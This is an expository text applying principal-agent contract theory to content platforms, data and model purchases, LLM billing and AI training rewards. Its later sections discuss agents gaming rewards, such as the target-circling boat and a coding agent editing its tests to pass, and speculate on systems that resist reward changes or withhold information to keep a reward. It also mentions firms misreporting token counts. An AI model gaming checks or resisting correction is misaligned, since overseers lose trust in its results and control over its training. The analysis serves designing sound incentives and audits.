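Every method so far starts from a model in which someone has already decided what counts as a state, a cost and a payment. In a real case, making these decisions can be harder than the calculation that follows. Six questions help to determine whether a case fits the model.

1. *The principal.* Who gains from the task and pays for it? If several parties do and they want different things, there is no single value to maximise.
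2. *The agent.* Who chooses the actions, and how far ahead does he plan?
3. *The observable state.* What result can both parties see, and could the agent change the record of it without doing the work?
4. *The cost.* How much more does the intended action cost the agent than his alternatives?
5. *The payment.* Does the agent want it, and does the principal give anything up by paying it?
6. *Enforcement.* Who makes sure that the principal pays what she promised and withholds what she said she would withhold?

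It also matters whether the action is hidden. A principal who can check it at low cost should pay for it directly and avoid paying the rent. If the case meets these conditions, the cost-over-probability rule gives a first estimate of what payment by results would cost.

### Creators and the platforms that pay them

A recommender system learns what its audience likes from what creators choose to upload. The platform cannot dictate what they upload or find out how people would respond to work that nobody makes. Wu and colleagues designed the PAMDP with this case in mind. They consider current revenue-sharing schemes inadequate, partly because such schemes have encouraged clickbait and misinformation. They see the same data problem in online shops, which can't judge demand for a new product until enough customers try it, and in gig platforms, which gather data only on the jobs that freelancers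 accept.

A content platform is the principal and earns money from advertising. The creator is the agent and bears the cost of production. The state is the record of the creator's channel, such as how many viewers stay or come back. The platform can watch any single video, but it can't judge how much care went into each of millions of videos, so the creator's action is effectively hidden.

Suppose that quality work keeps the audience with probability 0.7 and clickbait with probability 0.5, and that quality work costs the creator 0.1 more. To make quality work worthwhile for the creator, the payment for keeping the audience must be 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. The platform makes this payment seven times in ten, so it pays 0.35 on average for quality work, of which 0.25 is rent. It would pay much less if it could find a signal that better separates quality work from clickbait, such as whether viewers return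 a week later.

| What the platform pays for | Chance with quality | Chance with clickbait | Payment | Average payment | Creator's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience stays | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Better signal | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

A quality item costs 0.1 more to make than clickbait. If quality is worth 0.2 more to the platform, it is worth making, but the platform will pay for it only if the platform has the better signal. If quality is worth 0.5 more, the platform will pay for it with or without the better signal, and should be willing to spend up to 0.19 per item to get that signal.

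Existing payments can also counteract the new one. Suppose the platform already pays 0.5 per click, and clickbait gets a click with probability 0.6 and quality with probability 0.4. Clickbait then earns the creator an extra 0.1 on top of the 0.1 it saves him, so the payment for keeping the audience has to double to 1. The platform now pays an average of 0.9 per item for quality, when it would pay only 0.35 if it stopped paying for clicks.

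A creator who plans ahead also cares about his future audience. If a retained audience is worth 0.2 to him in later earnings, the payment can fall from 0.5 to 0.3. An established creator may need no payment. A creator who can abandon a failed channel and get a promotional boost for a new one needs a larger payment, because with the boost he loses less by failing.

In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), the platform rewards creators with attention by deciding who sees their work. This costs the platform no cash, but it can't give out attention freely, because each item and advert takes some of a viewer's time, and viewers leave if what they see isn't worth it. An item's quality is the creator's ability multiplied by their effort. The platform can set terms for quality itself but doesn't know each creator's ability, so this is a problem of hidden type,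 closer to an auction than to a PAMDP. In *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026), one creator's effort can also raise the quality of a rival's work, a benefit that a contract written for each creator separately would not account for.

The model fits content platforms least well on enforcement. The platform measures the result, calculates the payment and can usually rewrite the terms, while the creator sees only the figures it shows him, so he has little reason to believe a promise about next year's rates. The subgame-perfect contracts therefore seem a better guide than those that rely on long commitments. The assumption that each creator is too small to influence what the platform learns is reasonable for most, but a few stars bring in enough traffic to behave like strategic, returning agents.

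### Buying data and trained models

A company that buys a trained model can't see how much data went into it. In *Delegated Classification* (2023), the agent chooses how many examples to train a classifier on, and more examples cost him more. The principal tests the classifier on examples of her own and pays according to how many it gets right. The number of training examples is the hidden action, and the test score is the outcome.

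The size of the test makes a big difference. Suppose a classifier trained on the full data set is right 90 percent of the time, one trained on a small part of it is right 80 percent of the time, and using the full set costs the agent 1 more. The table shows three contracts that make the agent just willing to use the full set.

| The principal pays if | Payment | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| the classifier gets a single test example right | 10 | 9 |
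| it gets at least 86 of 100 right | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| it gets all 100 right | about 37,650 | 1.00 |

Nearly all of the payment is rent when there is a single test example, but the rent falls below 0.1 with 100 examples and a sensible pass mark. The last contract has the lowest average payment but is impractical, because it pays an enormous sum about once in 37,650 times. The linear program for the one-step problem minimises the expected payment, which can lead to contracts like this when the agent doesn't mind risk. A buyer may reasonably prefer the contract with the lowest maximum payment, which here has a pass mark of 86.

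The buyer may also not know how hard the problem is, so a low score could mean either too little data or a difficult task. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* credits Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2024) with showing that payment by performance can still come close to the best possible result. Poiani and colleagues, who use delegated learning to illustrate their model, assume that the buyer knows the outcome probabilities. This seems reasonable here, because she could estimate from her own experiments how accuracy grows with the amount of data.

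*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that the earlier contracts for data collection measure effort by the quantity of data and assume that every label is correct. It instead bases human annotators' pay on the tested quality of their labels. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) does this with golden questions, whose answers the company already knows. The method suits questions of fact but is harder to apply to questions about preferences, because a careful annotator may honestly disagree with the answer on file.

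The one-step model fits these cases well. Few of them need the full PAMDP, which becomes useful when the data arrive in batches and the result of one batch affects the next. With either model, a seller who sees the test examples can train on them, and if only the buyer sees them, she can understate the score and pay less. A third party who holds the examples and reports the result would solve both problems.

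### Paying for generated text

Firms that run large language models usually charge a fixed price per token (a short piece of text). A customer who pays for the best model can't easily tell whether a given answer came from a cheaper one. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proposes that the customer pay according to an automatic score for each answer. The firm is the agent, its hidden action is the choice of model, and its cost is mostly computing.

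The customer can estimate how each model scores from past data, but she doesn't know what it costs the firm to run. Saig and colleagues assume she knows only an upper limit b on how much more the best model costs than the cheapest. They look for contracts that make the firm use the best model whatever the costs within that limit. Such a contract works like a statistical test of whether the best model wrote the answer. Call the chance that a cheaper model passes FP (false positives), the chance that the best model passes TP (true positives) and the chance that it fails FN (false negatives). Then

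lowest maximum payment = b / (1 − (FP + FN)),

lowest average payment = b / (1 − FP/TP),

where in each case the customer uses the test that makes the error term as small as possible against the cheaper model that is hardest to tell apart. The creator example follows the same rule. There b is 0.1 and FP/TP is 0.5/0.7, which gives the average payment of 0.35.

Saig and colleagues calculated such contracts from published results for the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of the same open model, estimating running costs from energy use. For programming tasks, where the code either passes its tests or fails, the payment was about 15 percent higher when the customer didn't know those costs. Payments were higher for the easier of two sets of problems because the three models' pass rates were closer together. A hard task can therefore be cheap to contract for if only the best model can do it.

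For open-ended conversation, another language model, GPT-4, scored the responses from 1 to 10, and a higher score could never pay less. The contract with the lowest maximum payment pays nothing for the worst score, a base rate for the middle scores and a bonus for the best. Its maximum rises from $6.16 to $6.63 per million tokens when the costs are unknown. (The paper reports a 1.7 percent increase, but the two figures differ by 7.6 percent.) The contract with the lowest average payment pays only for the best score, so a risk-averse firm might refuse it.

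Saig and colleagues show that the customer can make up for a noisy evaluator by paying more. But if a firm learns to manipulate the evaluator by writing whatever it scores highly, a higher payment only makes the manipulation more profitable. They also acknowledge that real requests are far more varied than those in the benchmarks.

Later work adds to what the firm can hide. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, the agent chooses both the model and how many tokens to spend on each question, and the customer offers a share of the value of correct answers. As the share grows, the agent spends more tokens on the small model, then switches to the large one. For models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, the theory predicted a switch at a share of 0.367, but an agent that learned by trial and error switched at 0.409. A customer who relied on the theory and offered 0.38 would therefore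 have got the small model. The researchers chose the token prices, in most cases to make sure a switch would occur, and the main analysis assumes that checking answers costs nothing.

Other researchers have kept payment by quantity and tried to prevent firms from misreporting it. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that payment per token gives a firm reason to misreport how it divided the text into tokens, and proposes payment per character instead. That removes the incentive to misreport tokens, but not the incentive to use a cheaper model. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on a trusted third party who can see the model's probabilities for each next token. This auditor tests the firm's reports one after another until the evidence is strong enough.

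*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) considers an employee who uses AI and may skip checking its work. More computation is worthwhile only if it adds more verified output per dollar than the current average. To get the right amount of checking, the expected fine for a defect should equal the damage it does. If audits catch one defect in ten, the fine must be ten times the damage. Limited liability rules out such fines in a PAMDP, so a customer who can't collect them has to pay a bonus for clean work and leave the agent some rent.

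### Contracts with firms and rewards for policies

Giving an AI agent incentives can mean that a customer pays the firm that runs the agent, or that a designer uses a reward to train the agent's policy. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) concedes that treating AI agents as if they maximised money partly conflates them with their providers. The table applies the six questions to each case.

| | Contract with the firm | Reward used in training |
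|---|---|---|
| Principal | The customer | The designer, though users and others are affected |
| Agent | The firm | The policy that training changes |
| Observable state | A test result or finished job | Whatever the training program records |
| Cost of acting | Computing, staff, checking | None, unless the designer adds one |
| Payment | Money, which the customer gives up | A number, which costs nothing to issue |
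| Enforcement | Courts, reputation or a third party | The training program |

The contract with the firm is an ordinary case of hidden action. The firm wants the money regardless of the model's objective, and it chooses the model, the instructions and the amount of computing. If a job has several stages, such as finding a fault and then repairing it, the firm can plan across them as the contractor did in the earlier examples. Ivanov and colleagues describe this kind of setting, with AI agents hosted by different parties. They contrast contracts with reward shaping, which they say assumes unrealistic control over each agent's training and ignores the cost of intervening.

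In one sentence of their conclusion, Wu and colleagues suggest that their model offers insight into AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The link they propose is "steering AI behaviors through reward-shaping in its training environment", but they don't develop it. Others had already made a fuller case for the connection.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

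In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare misspecified reward functions to incomplete contracts between people. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people fail to foresee some circumstances, find others too costly to describe, and cannot prove certain facts to a court. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers overlook things, run out of time, or want something that no known method can turn into a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard a misspecified reward as the normal case and recommend designing for it.

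Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system collected points by circling the same targets and never finished the race. They also describe a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker whose contract didn't mention vases would still walk around it, because she knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom fill the gap in her contract, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will also need some way to consult such outside norms.

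The comparison explains why a reward may be wrong. A PAMDP assumes that the principal knows her own reward and only has to find the payments, so most of the PAMDP framework addresses a different problem. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account mostly conceptual and tries to turn it into an optimisation problem, with the language model as the agent.

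### Rewards that cost nothing

The most obvious difference from a PAMDP is that a designer doesn't lose the reward she gives, so she can freely multiply all the rewards by a hundred. She can also make them negative, since limited liability protects people and firms with limited money, and an AI agent doesn't need that protection. As with payments, only the difference between the rewards for success and failure matters at a given step, so rewards of 0.6 and −0.6 create the same incentive as 1.2 and 0.

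If paying the agent costs the designer nothing, the agent's rent is no loss to the designer, who no longer needs to minimise it. The agent's right to refuse the contract also disappears. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a language model as implicitly accepting or rejecting its contract, but it is hard to say what rejection would mean for a model in training.

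The designer could go further and "sell the firm" to the agent, the solution that contract theorists usually exclude. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's version, she gives the AI system a reward that reflects everything she cares about. For a program that labels photographs, this might include the growth of the network and the bad publicity from an offensive label. She doesn't need to charge the system for this reward, so it doesn't matter that the system has no money. But she still has to be able to write the reward down, which was the original problem.

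Incentives still matter when payments are free, because a policy trained to maximise its total reward still responds to its continuation value. In the example with the difficult repair, rewards of 1 for success at the start and 3 for the repair lead the agent to fail on purpose. A designer who sets the reward for each stage separately can make the same mistake. She might reward a coding agent for writing a program and more for fixing faults in it, and end up with a policy that leaves faults to fix. Checking rewards for this mistake seems to be the most useful application of the PAMDP for a designer, and it requires only the agent's half of the backward pass.

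A related problem arises when the agent's task ends before its effects do. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies a principal who can reward outcomes but not actions, because she can only partly observe or interpret what the agent does. In one example, an AI assistant expects a dissatisfied user to leave. It might then risk a highly disruptive answer, because its reward covers only their interactions and not any lasting harm to the user afterward. In a PAMDP, the remedy would be to account for the later harm in the payment for the final state, if anyone can measure that harm in time.

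Training rewards can also cost the designer money if she has to pay a person to judge each result. In the PAMDP, observation is free and payment is costly, while the reverse is true for her. The creator example can still guide her, since she needs fewer judgments for the same confidence when a signal separates good work from bad more sharply. The size of a reward can matter too. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, the model's reply includes an entropy term, which keeps it from simply choosing whatever scores highest. Larger rewards outweigh that term and change the model's behaviour, even though nobody pays them.

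### Whether the policy values the payment

A contract works because the agent already wants money when he signs it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an AI system, unlike a person, gets its aims from its designer and should, in principle, share the designer's. Reward also plays a different role in training, where an algorithm uses it to adjust the policy. The finished policy may repeat behavior that earned reward in the past without valuing reward, and it may not respond if someone later changes the offer.

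They answer that a conflict of interest appears as soon as the written reward differs from what the designer wants. The system then does well by its own reward while leaving her worse off. They call such systems "weakly strategic", a term that doesn't require the system to have desires. They call systems that might manipulate people or resist changes to their reward "strongly strategic", and regard their remarks on these as speculative. One of those remarks relates to commitment. If a designer plans to revise the reward later, a system that could foresee this might withhold information to keep the old reward, so the first reward should make later revision easy.

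One can test whether a finished agent responds to incentives by changing the offer and observing how its behavior changes. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) takes this approach to personal AI agents that keep working for the same user. It claims only that a policy whose actions depend on its role, its memory and how long it has served behaves as if it discounted the future, and that one can measure this. It does not claim that the agent cares about its future. The paper's theoretical model reduces effort to a single number and lets the principal fix the chance of detecting poor work, but a real agent might adapt to the checks.

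The calculations require only that the agent act as if it were maximising its payoff, because contract theory doesn't model the agent's internal workings. But the agent must act this way under the payments the principal plans to use. An agent that responds to small bonuses in a test may not respond the same way to large ones or to a promise about a later stage. The least-payment contract would be a poor choice for such an agent because it relies on an exact best response.

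### Results reached the wrong way

The PAMDP assumes that both parties see the true state. In practice, the principal bases payment on a record of the state, which the agent may be able to change. For example, a coding agent might earn a payment when its program passes the tests. As with quality and clickbait, a careful fix costs 0.1 and passes with probability 0.7, while a quick one is free and passes with probability 0.5. If the agent can also edit the tests, doing so costs 0.05 and lets it pass with probability 0.95.

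By Hermalin and Katz's test, no payment for passing can now induce the careful fix, because an agent that edits the tests four times in nine and makes a quick fix otherwise also passes with probability 0.7, at an average cost of only about 0.02. The same is true of training rewards, even though they are free to give and can be negative. Stronger optimisation may make the problem worse. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes 2022 research which found that more capable agents often exploit flaws in a reward, and get a higher measured reward but a lower true reward than less capable agents.

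However, the model can include cheating as one more action, and the principal can then calculate what she needs. Suppose she audits the work and pays nothing if she finds that the agent edited the tests. If the audit catches at least 37 percent of such cases and never accuses an honest agent, the original payment of 0.5 is enough again. The audit works by improving the record, which no change in the payments could do.

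This helps only with the kinds of cheating the principal has thought of. A PAMDP needs a full list of the agent's actions, and the boat that circled its targets did something nobody had listed. Human contracts have the same gap, but a court can judge afterwards that the worker should have known better, and the worker expects it to. A designer can approximate this by reviewing what the agent did and revising the reward.

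### Tasks that are only partly measured

A reward that covers only part of the job can do harm even when the agent is honest. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. Their best-known example, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount it, is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. She spends more time preparing them for the test and less on harder-to-measure skills, such as creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may be better than pay tied to scores.

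Suppose a worker on a fixed salary is willing to work eight hours and divides them evenly between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The first five hours on each task are worth 1 per hour to the principal and further hours are worth nothing, so she gets 8. A bonus for the measured task persuades him to work ten hours, but he spends all of them on that task. She now gets 5 and has to pay the bonus, so she is worse off even though he works more.

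In a PAMDP this can't happen, because everything the principal values about an action shows up in the next state. That assumption is harmless when the state contains every result that matters. It may fail on a content platform, where viewers' trust may take years to show, or with purchased data, where the test may miss rare cases. Holmström and Milgrom's lesson is to check what a payment leaves out before making it stronger, and sometimes to weaken it on purpose.

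Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a self-driving car. It is easy to reward the car for speed but hard to reward it for letting other drivers merge, so rewarding speed less may make the car a better driver overall. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) also treat the gap between a system's stated objective and what people want as a principal-agent problem.

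The analogy is imperfect because a teacher on a fixed salary still teaches out of care for her pupils or her reputation, and a policy trained from scratch has no such motives. If the designer weakens the reward for speed, the car may drive slowly without being any more considerate. Weak incentives work only if something else already produces the unmeasured behaviour. A language model can meet that condition more easily, since it may have learned a good deal of considerate behaviour in training before anyone rewards it for a particular task. A strong reward for the measured part of the task could then displace that behaviour, as the bonus did with the teacher.
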